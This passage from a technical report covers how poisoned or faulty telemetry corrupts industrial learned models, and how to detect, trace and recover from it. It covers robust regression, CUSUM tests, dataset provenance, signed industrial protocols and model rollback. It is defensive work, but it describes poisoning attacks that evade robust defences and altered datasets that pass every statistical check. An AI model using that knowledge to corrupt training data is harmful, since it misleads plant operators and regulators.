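On health, loan and house-price data, TRIM's error stayed within 1% of the error of a model trained on clean data. Jagielski and colleagues noted that earlier work had rarely considered poisoning of more than 20% of the training data.

Later results are less encouraging. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* that most such defences need to know in advance what share of the records is false, which engineers rarely know. In one artificial example, TRIM began to keep false records once they passed about 24% of the total, even though it was given the correct share. When the false records were hard to distinguish from good ones, most of the defences made the model less accurate than using no defence at all.

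Dropping the worst-fitting records can make a model learn a fault faster than ordinary least squares would. The faulty meter from earlier in this report recorded $1.9x$ instead of $2x$. If a share $p$ of the window comes from the faulty period, the fitted line lies $0.1p\,x$ from the good records and $0.1(1-p)\,x$ from the bad ones. After day 45 of the 90-day window, more than half the records are faulty, so the good records fit worse and the method drops them.

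Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose an alternative, BayesClean, which estimates the uncertainty of each prediction and rejects records that are too far from the prediction given that uncertainty. It doesn't require knowing what share of the records is false, and it beat most of the other defences when that share exceeded 20% to 30%. A method that checks the model against a small set of trusted records also did well on three of the four datasets. None of the four came from an industrial plant, though one recorded the energy use of household appliances.

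These methods also ignore the order of the records, which is useful information in telemetry. If the records rejected by a robust fit are scattered across many instruments, they are probably ordinary noise. If most come from one meter in the same fortnight, an engineer has something definite to investigate. A utility could therefore use robust fitting to list records for inspection rather than delete them automatically. This would also protect rare but correct records, such as demand on the coldest day of the year.

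### Change-point tests

Change-point tests look for the moment when a signal's behaviour changed. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations that would mean little one at a time:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

Here $z_t$ is how far the latest value lies above its expected level, in standard deviations, and $k$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm triggers when $S_t$ exceeds a limit $h$, and a second sum detects falls.

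Suppose the tank's hourly average balance normally has a standard deviation of 0.25 cubic metres an hour. The inflow meter then starts to read 5% low, which shifts the balance by one standard deviation. No single hour looks unusual, but with the common settings $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, the cumulative sum grows by about 0.5 standard deviations an hour and reaches the limit after roughly ten hours. According to standard statistical tables, a two-sided chart with these settings gives a false alarm about once every 465 readings, or every 19 days.

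CUSUM's result depends on how the expected level is set. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) traces CUSUM to a 1954 paper by Page. It notes that research on drift in learned models sets this level differently and rarely discusses how much a process normally varies. Many drift detectors use the running average of the readings so far. If a meter drifts slowly, the average follows it, and deviations from it stay small.

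Other tests compare the whole distribution of recent readings with that of a reference period, as *End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment* (2025) describes. They can catch a change in a signal's noise even if its average stays the same, but they also react to ordinary changes in production. *Anytime-valid goodness-of-fit test by e-spacings* (2026) deals with this by adjusting for known causes. Using 13,910 measurements from 16 chemical sensors exposed to six gases, it removes the effect of the gas and its concentration before testing for drift. This works in a laboratory, where the gas and its concentration are known, but a soft sensor's operators often don't know the true concentration.

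In *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026), which covers models of 3D printing, a drift alarm pauses monitoring and starts a model update. If a sensor fault caused the alarm, the update would build that fault into the model, so a plant should check the instrument first.

### Comparison with a trusted earlier period

A plant can also keep a model fitted to data from a period when it had good reason to trust its instruments, such as the weeks after a full calibration, and compare every later version with it. In the faulty-meter example, each daily refit changes the slope by only about 0.06%, so a comparison with the previous day's model would never reveal the fault. The gap from the fixed model, however, grows to the full 5%.

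Checking new readings against a fixed model catches slow changes that the other tests miss because they adapt to them. But the model only covers the conditions in the data it was fitted to, so one fitted in summer can't be used to check readings from January. It also can't distinguish a failing meter from ageing equipment, and it is only as reliable as the data it was fitted to.

Engineers also need to decide how small an error matters. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (2025), which describes a detector for nuclear reactor signals trained only on normal data, treats false values very close to the true ones as undetectable but harmless. That is reasonable for an operator making a decision in the next minute, but less so for training data, because small errors that persist build up in a refitted model.

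### Can statistics show that a dataset was altered?

Engineers who design controllers from recorded experiments have only one short dataset to check. *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems* (Russo, 2022) argues that detection needs prior knowledge of the plant and its signals, but that this knowledge may be biased, so detection also needs statistical tests that don't rely on it.

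One test asks whether the recorded inputs still explain the plant's response. Suppose an export script shifts the timestamps on the heater commands by an hour. Each command would still look normal, but the temperatures would no longer follow from them. Russo simulated a small system in which the recorded inputs had lost their connection with the response in this way. The test measures explanatory power with an F-statistic, and values above about 4 or 5 usually mean that the inputs matter:

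| Number of samples | Sound data | Altered data |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7.35 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 29.05 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 233.35 | 0.15 |

The contrast is much clearer with more data. With 15 samples, as in the reactor record Digge and colleagues used, a sound dataset passes by a fairly small margin.

Two more tests use the residuals. False values that are unrelated to the plant's natural noise tend to make the residuals larger, so an engineer who knows the normal noise level can spot the increase. A false reading also disturbs the residuals at consecutive steps, creating a correlation between them that sound data wouldn't have.

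Russo then showed in a simulation that some altered datasets pass all of these tests and still change the fitted model considerably. The simulated system was linear with four variables, and the adversary could read and change the whole dataset. Passing the tests is therefore only modest evidence that a dataset is sound, though failing one is good evidence that something is wrong. Russo suggests watermarking or encrypting the data, which would replace statistical testing with proof of where the data came from.

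### The cost of false alarms

A check that runs once a second makes 86,400 decisions a day, so even a 0.1% false alarm rate produces about 86 false alarms a day. If someone falsified the signal once a year, staff would see more than 31,000 false alarms for each true one, and they would soon stop checking them.

| How the plant applies the check to one signal | False alarms |
|---|---|
| Every second | 86 a day |
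| Every second, with an alarm only after two failures in a row | One every 12 days |
| On each hourly average | One every 42 days |
| Once before each weekly refit | One every 19 years |

The second row assumes that errors in consecutive seconds are independent. They rarely are, because a pump starting up can disturb a balance for a minute, so the real figure would be worse. A site with 500 signals would have 500 times as many alarms in each row, or about 43,000 a day if it checked every second and one every two weeks if it checked before each refit.

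Repeated checking also raises the false-alarm rate of ordinary statistical tests, which are usually designed for a single look at the data. "Anytime-valid" tests, such as the one applied to the gas sensors, keep their limit on false alarms however often an engineer checks.

Training data can be checked more slowly than live readings. An operator watching a tank needs a warning within minutes, but if a model is refitted every Sunday, the week's readings can be checked as late as Saturday. The Australian edition of *AI Data Security* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025) recommends cleaning data before every round of training. Slower checks can still miss brief faults. Nijsse and colleagues used a rule that tolerates errors in 1% of rows, which would pass a batch in which a meter failed for 14 minutes each day. Those errors would hardly affect a regression model, but a few false records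 can cause missed anomalies in a detector that compares each reading with its nearest neighbours.

The acceptable false-alarm rate also depends on what happens after an alarm. Sizewell could tolerate many unnecessary warnings, but a system that deleted flagged records or shut down a process would need to be far more accurate.

MITRE recommends reducing false alarms by suppressing alerts that fully match approved maintenance or other authorized work. This is sensible, since maintenance probably causes most odd readings. But the person, the equipment and the change all have to match exactly. The attack on the smaller Polish heat plant took place during maintenance, so a looser match could have hidden it.

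### Separating drift from intent

All of these methods can show that a reading is probably wrong, but they are much less able to show why. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) points out that attackers can falsify data during a genuine change in conditions, when the false records may look like useful information about the new conditions.

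The shape of a change in telemetry is weak evidence of tampering. Suppose one suspicious change in 1,000 is deliberate, and that 90% of deliberate changes are abrupt, compared with 30% of innocent ones. Finding that a change is abrupt then raises the probability that it was deliberate from 0.1% to only 0.3%. Now suppose the engineer finds that an unapproved account overwrote the value in the historian, and that this happens in half of deliberate cases but only one innocent case in 1,000. That evidence alone would raise the probability to about 33%, though an administrator's mistake would still be the more likely explanation. These numbers are invented, but the difference between the two kinds of evidence is realistic.

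The most useful evidence shows where the error entered. If a meter wears out, the device and the historian hold the same wrong value. If the values differ, something changed the reading during or after transmission, and wear can't explain it. A technician can also remove the meter and test it on a calibration rig. If it reads correctly there but the historian's values are 5% low, the next places to look are the meter's installation and the scaling in the controller. The controller's change log may name the person who edited the scaling.

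The direction of drift can also help reveal falsified readings, especially where somebody would benefit from it. Sound instruments drift up about as often as down, so a dozen would all drift the same way by chance only about once in 2,000 times. A shared direction is therefore good evidence of a shared cause, which may be a person or badly adjusted calibration equipment. If a dozen emissions instruments all drifted towards cleaner results, a regulator should ask questions, although the similar pattern at Sizewell may have come from the calibration equipment.

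The system in *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* uses a language model to diagnose soft sensor faults from shift logs and maintenance records. It chooses among causes such as a biased measurement, a change of scale or a change of load, but falsification is not an option, so it would probably diagnose a deliberate change to a scaling factor as an ordinary scaling fault. That diagnosis would still send an engineer to the right controller. The method also needs usable records, which Texas City's level transmitter did not have.

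Investigators have to collect this evidence before repairs destroy it. Restoring a controller to factory settings erased the logs at the Polish plant, and recalibrating a meter removes the error a technician could have measured. Where safety allows, staff should copy the controller's configuration and logs, and record the meter's reading against a reference, before they correct anything.

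## Proving where data came from and recovering a model

Calibration certificates and change logs help investigators only if someone kept them. Provenance tracking makes this record-keeping systematic, so an engineer can check whether a stored reading matches what the device sent and which readings trained a particular model.

### From a signed reading to a traceable model

Provenance systems depend on hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a piece of data, and changing a single digit of the data produces a completely different hash. A digital signature is a code that a device calculates from a message using a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the message came from the holder of the secret key and that nobody has changed it since.

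Ideally, a sensor would sign each reading together with the time and a sequence number. Without the time, an attacker could resend a genuine message from last week and it would still pass. Stuxnet hid its attack by replaying old values. But many industrial sensors can't sign anything, because they report their measurements as an electrical current. The first device able to sign is then the controller or a gateway, a small computer that passes messages between networks. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that an executive at the chipmaker Qualcomm has called for "attested sensors", which can authenticate their own data. Qualcomm has a commercial interest in the idea, but it is sound, because a value can change undetected at any point before it is first signed.

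After the reading reaches the historian, the archive itself needs protection. *AI Data Security* recommends a signed provenance database with an append-only ledger, to which staff can add entries but in which they can't quietly alter old ones. A common design links each entry to the one before it:

$$h_t = H(h_{t-1},\, d_t)$$

Here $d_t$ is entry number $t$, $H$ is the hash function and $h_t$ is the resulting hash. If somebody changes an old entry, its hash changes, and so does every later one. An administrator who controlled the whole ledger could recalculate all of these hashes, so an outsider, such as an external auditor, should keep a copy of the latest one.

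An append-only archive still allows corrections. The agencies advise signing the original data and having each person who revises it sign the revision, which the database stores as a new entry. Both the wrong and corrected values remain available, much as AEMO publishes a separate file for each revision of its demand record.

Before each refit, software copies or marks the exact records in the training window and hashes them. For a 90-day window, it can hash each day's data, then combine the hashes in pairs until a single hash, called a Merkle root, represents the whole window. If two versions of the window differ in only one day, their roots will differ, and comparing the hashes level by level finds that day in seven steps. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes systems that calculate one root for the data, preparation code, settings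 and finished model together. Because that root covers the code, editing an export script would change it too.

The last link connects the dataset to the model. In *Attestream* (2026), a design for continuous data streams, each model's record contains the model's hash, a pointer to the data that trained it and a pointer to the earlier model it started from. An engineer can follow these pointers back through every ancestor. *Atlas* (2025) does something similar with signed statements about each step of data processing and training. Each statement includes the hashes of the statements about that step's inputs.

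Some designs track each record separately. Training software usually shuffles its data, so one batch can mix records from many suppliers. *Sentry* (2025) therefore attaches a hash and a source label to every data point and checks them as the data loads. LIFEDATA, one of the systems in the literature review, also records who labelled each example. In a chip factory, that would help engineers find every record labelled by a technician who had been mistaking leaking valves for worn pumps.

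*Attestream* stores its records on a blockchain, which is useful when companies that don't trust one another share data. A single plant probably doesn't need one. A signed log, with copies held by two departments that don't report to the same manager, would provide most of the benefit at much lower cost.

### What a signature can't show

Suppose a technician removes a thermometer from a pipe for cleaning and doesn't push it all the way back in. The fluid is at 180 °C, but the thermometer reads 171 °C. It signs this value with the correct key and timestamp, the historian stores it unchanged, and the dataset's hash matches. Every check passes, and the surrogate learns from a temperature 9 °C too low. A calibration error would have the same effect.

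*AI Data Security* says that content credentials, a type of signed metadata for media files, can't by themselves show whether the content is "true". Signed telemetry has the same limit. If the level transmitter at Texas City had signed its readings, the signatures would have been valid but the recorded level would still have been wrong. Signatures might not have stopped the tampering at Berkshire Power either, since the staff who ran the monitors could have held the signing keys.

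The value of a signature also depends on where the first device signs:

| Where the reading went wrong | Signed at the sensor | Signed at a gateway above the controller | Hashed only after reaching the historian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor miscalibrated or out of position | Not exposed | Not exposed | Not exposed |
| Wrong scaling factor in the controller | Exposed, if the historian also keeps the signed raw reading | Not exposed | Not exposed |
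| Value changed between the gateway and the historian | Exposed | Exposed | Not exposed |
| Stored value overwritten later | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |

The last row is the easiest to achieve, and it covers a common situation. Suppose a plant with 500 signals learns that an intruder had a historian administrator's password for 30 days. Unless the readings were signed or hashed, all 15,000 signal-days are suspect. If they were, software can recheck every stored reading, and engineers need to distrust only those that fail. Engineers could also check for deleted readings by looking for missing sequence numbers.

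Provenance also helps engineers trace a fault to the sensor. If every provenance check passes but the thermometer disagrees with a second instrument, they can rule out the network and the archive and inspect the thermometer on site.

Authenticated messages might have shortened the investigation at Maroochy, where an engineer had to renumber a pumping station to show that messages sent under its original number were false. The central computer could have rejected any message without a valid signature. But Boden was using the contractor's equipment, which might have held a valid key.

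### Industrial standards for authenticated messages

Most industrial protocols, the message formats that controllers and supervisory systems use, date from a time when engineers assumed that everything on a plant's network was trustworthy. The main ones now have authenticated versions:

| Protocol | Typical use | Authenticated version |
|---|---|---|
| Modbus | Simple messages between controllers and other devices | Modbus/TCP Security |
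| DNP3 | SCADA systems, particularly at utilities | DNP3 Secure Authentication |
| EtherNet/IP | Factory automation | CIP Security |
| BACnet | Heating, ventilation and other building systems | BACnet Secure Connect |
| OPC UA | Exchanging data between equipment from different makers | Built in, with a choice of security settings |

*Cyber security of OT networks* (2025), a survey, identifies OPC UA and the secure version of DNP3 as the main options for a site that needs authentication and encryption. However, *An Experimental Study of Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection for OPC UA* (2026) notes that sites may run OPC UA without encryption for speed or compatibility. According to *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), by CISA and four other US departments and agencies, most operational technology networks have no authentication or encryption, and sites often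 disable the secure versions of protocols to simplify integration.

### Why many operators don't use them

In February 2026 CISA published *Barriers to Secure OT Communication: Why Johnny Can't Authenticate*, based on interviews with operators in the water, transport, chemical, energy and food sectors. WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026) summarizes the main finding, which is that the technology already exists and the obstacles are cost, complexity and operational risk. The report says that secure versions of industrial protocols have been available for over two decades (quoted by MeriTalk), but the secure version of Modbus appeared only in 2018 (*Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0*, 2026). Since industrial equipment can stay in service for decades, many of today's Modbus devices are older than that version.

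Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* reports that operators told CISA that upgrading a component to support secure communication can cost as much as the component did originally, sometimes with a licence fee on top. They also have to manage certificates, the files that tie each device to its key. Operators feared that an expired certificate could cause a system to drop a critical safety message. Often nobody is clearly responsible for this work, because operations staff look after the field devices and the security team looks after the certificates.

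Messages can be signed without being encrypted. Signing shows who sent a message and that nobody altered it, while encryption hides the contents. Many of those interviewed also assumed that secure communication meant encrypting everything, which would make it harder to monitor traffic and find faults. CISA recommends signing widely and encrypting selectively, for example to protect passwords. Its zero trust guide adds that signing alone is generally safer for operations, since an expired certificate won't stop the plant if the messages remain readable.

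The delay that signing adds is a serious problem for some equipment. IEC 61850, a standard for electrical substations, requires certain protection messages to arrive within 3 milliseconds, and an old device might not be able to calculate a signature in that time. The delay matters little for training data, because a temperature reading can reach the historian a second late without harming anything. A plant could therefore leave its fastest control messages unsigned and still sign the copy it archives.

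A site with old equipment can also "wrap" its traffic by leaving the old protocol in place and adding gateways that sign and encrypt messages between parts of the network. *Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0* describes a version that collects data from insecure devices into a single OPC UA server. Wrapping is cheaper than replacing controllers, but it protects data only after it reaches the gateway, as the table of signing points shows. Richard Groome of the security company e2e-assure told Industrial News (*CISA flags OT comms barriers for operators*, 2026) that hardware limits, supplier restrictions or the terms of a safety certification can make retrofitting impossible. He recommends closer monitoring for those sites, a kind of service his company sells.

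### How many sites have adopted them

The most useful measurements are several years old and cover only devices that researchers could reach from the internet. *Missed Opportunities* (2022) scanned for ten industrial and internet-of-things protocols that can run over TLS, which also protects ordinary web traffic. Only 6.5% of the 967,551 deployments used TLS. Among those running secure variants of traditional industrial protocols, the share was 0.4%. Of the deployments that used TLS, 42% had insecure settings, such as compromised keys or no access control, so fewer than 4% of the total used TLS without a known flaw.

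*Easing the Conscience with OPC UA* (2020) examined 1,114 OPC UA systems and found configuration faults in 92% of them. About a quarter had turned off communication security. On 44%, anyone could read and write values on industrial devices without logging in, and so could have changed readings before they were archived.

These figures probably make the average plant look worse than it is, since a well-run site wouldn't put its controllers on the internet. They are better evidence that a plant can choose a secure protocol and still configure it insecurely. They also cover only the protection of data in transit. There seems to be no comparable count of plants that sign readings at the source, or that can trace a surrogate back to its training data.

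### Recovering a contaminated model

Suppose a plant refits a surrogate every week on the latest 90 days of data, and the meter that supplies the model's target values starts to read 5% low on day 0. The last refit before the fault was three days earlier. A technician finds the fault and repairs the meter on day 50. By then, the plant has refitted the model seven times on data that includes false readings.

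**Finding the affected period.** Engineers need to know when the false readings started, but a failed calibration on day 50 shows only that the meter was wrong by then. A change-point test or a comparison with a second instrument may supply a date. Otherwise, it is safest to treat every reading since the last good calibration as suspect. If that calibration was 18 months ago, the whole training window is suspect, even if the plant has kept its archive well.

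**Taking the model out of service.** The plant can return to the version fitted on day −3, which contains none of the false readings. That version will be 53 days old and may no longer work in a fast-changing process, as Choi and colleagues found with their fixed models. If it is a forecasting model, engineers also have to repair the recent readings it takes as inputs.

The alternative is to do without a learned model for a while. *New report urges stronger OT security* (The IT Nerd, 2026) cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organizations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. That is worrying for a plant that has lost its control system, but losing a surrogate is usually less serious. A power station can measure its exhaust with a gas analyser, a chip factory can physically measure more wafers, and grid planners can run the conventional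 solver. These substitutes are slower or more expensive, and operators have to keep them working.

**Rebuilding the dataset.** By the next scheduled refit, on day 53, the 90-day window holds 37 days of good data from before the fault, 50 days of bad data and three good days since the repair. Engineers have several options:

| Option | Data available on day 53 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the affected days | 40 days | The model may not see enough of the plant's normal conditions |
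| Replace them with older data | 90 days, the oldest from 140 days ago | The plant may have aged or changed since then |
| Divide the affected readings by 0.95 | 90 days | This works only if the error stayed at 5% throughout |
| Wait for the bad data to leave the window | None until day 140 | The plant needs a substitute for three months |

The third option is the most attractive when technicians measured the error before they repaired the meter. A gradual drift is harder to correct, because engineers have to estimate how large the error was on each day. Either way, they should store the corrected values as a new version and keep the originals, in case the correction is wrong.

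Engineers need to test the refitted model against a measurement that doesn't come from the repaired meter's old readings. They can also refit on the original, uncorrected dataset and compare the two models. The difference is the effect of the bad data, and staff can use it to identify which past forecasts or emissions reports to revisit.

If engineers fine-tuned the current model from the version fitted on day 46, removing the false records from the latest data would not be enough, because that version was already trained on them. The record of each model's parent shows how far back they have to go. For a virtual metrology system that applies small corrections after each wafer, resetting the corrections may be enough if the main model is sound.

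A plant whose staff have falsified readings for years may have no earlier model worth restoring and no sound data to train a new one. It has to fix the instrument, collect new data and use a conventional method until it has enough data for training.

### Why recovery fails without dataset versions

Many plants keep a historian and a folder of old models but no copy of the data that trained each model. Suppose that, after the repair, an administrator corrects the 50 days of false readings in the historian. A month later, an engineer wants to know whether the model from day 25 was affected. She reruns the query that produced its training data, gets the corrected values, and concludes that the model is fine. The model still contains the error, but the historian no longer holds the false readings that would reveal it.

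Without versions, engineers also can't reproduce an old model. If a refit gives different predictions, the cause might be the corrected readings, a new version of the preparation script or a different choice of window, and engineers can't tell which. They may discard every model from the past year, including sound ones.

A hash identifies a dataset but can't recreate it, so the plant has to keep the data as well. *AI Data Security* accepts that organizations may need to delete material that is no longer relevant. A sensible rule for a surrogate would be to keep training data while any model trained on it, directly or through an earlier version, remains in service.

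Keeping the data used to train each model doesn't take much storage. A site that records 500 signals once a second, at 16 bytes a reading, produces about 0.7 gigabytes a day. Saving a separate copy of the 90-day window for each weekly refit would take about 3.2 terabytes a year. Storing each reading once, with a short list of the records each model used, would take about 250 gigabytes a year.

Signatures can take up more space than the readings they protect. The quantum-resistant methods that the agencies recommend produce signatures of roughly 2,400 bytes or more, so signing every reading separately would add over 100 gigabytes a day at the same site. Signing each signal's readings in one-minute batches cuts this to under 2 gigabytes, but one altered value then invalidates the whole batch.

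CISA's zero trust guide warns against treating the historian as a backup. Some historians store engineering data, but plants still need dedicated backups of controller logic, startup values and other settings, and should test them regularly. Repairing a dataset helps little if a controller restored from an old backup applies an outdated scaling factor to new readings.

Recovery can be slow even after ordinary incidents. SANS Institute (2025) surveyed more than 330 industrial security professionals and found that organizations detected nearly half of incidents within 24 hours but took more than a month to fully remediate almost one in five. A contaminated model would probably take longer to detect, because nothing stops working.

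### What the official guidance adds

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC covers any learned model connected to industrial equipment, and several of its recommendations apply to training data. It advises operators to keep control of the data, even when a supplier has remote, cloud or overseas access to it, and to specify in contracts how suppliers may use it. It also advises them to prefer systems that push data out of the control network over systems that reach in to fetch it, and to use one-way transfer with audited staging areas where data must reach the business network.

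One-way transfer stops an intruder in the business network from using the link to reach the controllers or the original historian, but it protects the model less well. *Cyber security of OT networks* describes a typical layout in which a copy of the historian sits in a buffer zone between the plant and business networks. If data scientists train on that copy, anyone who can alter it can alter the model. Comparing the copy's hashes with the original's before each refit would detect such changes, provided that the original's hashes also travel out through the one-way link.

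The agencies recommend both thresholds for reverting to non-AI systems and alternative sensors, and the two work best together. Because a refitted model comes to agree with a faulty meter, a threshold based on the gap between them might trip only after somebody repaired the meter. A threshold based on an independent measurement, such as a laboratory sample, would trip earlier and point to the right cause. Operators should also plan in advance how to bypass or replace the model, and should log its inputs and outputs with timestamps so that engineers can trace which decisions relied on a bad version.

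*AI Data Security*, published seven months earlier by several of the same agencies, says more about the data themselves. It asks operators to use signed revisions and an append-only ledger, and to verify the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, it advises aborting the training and auditing the whole database. For a plant that refits every week, aborting causes little disruption, because last week's model can usually stay in service.

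Much of that document concerns datasets collected from the web, and not all of its advice suits a plant. Its advice not to store suspicious data is poor for telemetry if taken literally, because a strange reading may be a real fault or the only evidence of tampering. Moving such records to a separate, clearly labelled archive would keep them out of training without destroying them.

### Voluntary duties and who pays

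The December guidance states that all the actions it describes are voluntary. Some operators have binding duties from other sources. For example, EPA requires a daily test of soft sensors for emissions, but that test doesn't check where the training data came from.

The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group that includes security vendors, argues that guidance alone has not worked and has called for a binding directive on operational technology owned by federal agencies (Greig, 2026, *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*). It cited a government audit in which only 7 of 22 civilian agencies had fully met a requirement, due in September 2024, to list their networked industrial and internet-of-things devices. So even a binding requirement can go unmet, and such a directive would not apply to the private companies and local utilities that run most of the plants discussed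 here.

Some evidence suggests that mandatory rules help. In *State of ICS/OT Security 2025*, the full report on the SANS survey, Christopher (2025) found that sites under such rules had about as many incidents as others but about 50% fewer financial losses and safety impacts. Regulated sites may also be larger and better funded, so the rules may not explain the whole difference.

The operator pays most of the costs, including new devices, licences, staff training and any downtime. A small water utility has to manage the same certificates as a large one with far fewer people. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026, makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration. According to The IT Nerd, they include better funding for operators with few resources. The coalition's members would benefit from some of that spending.

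An operator can cut costs by starting with the signals a model uses. At a site with 500 signals, a soft sensor that reads ten instruments and learns from one gas analyser depends on only 11. The operator could sign those 11 signals at the nearest gateway and save a hashed copy of each training window without replacing any controllers.
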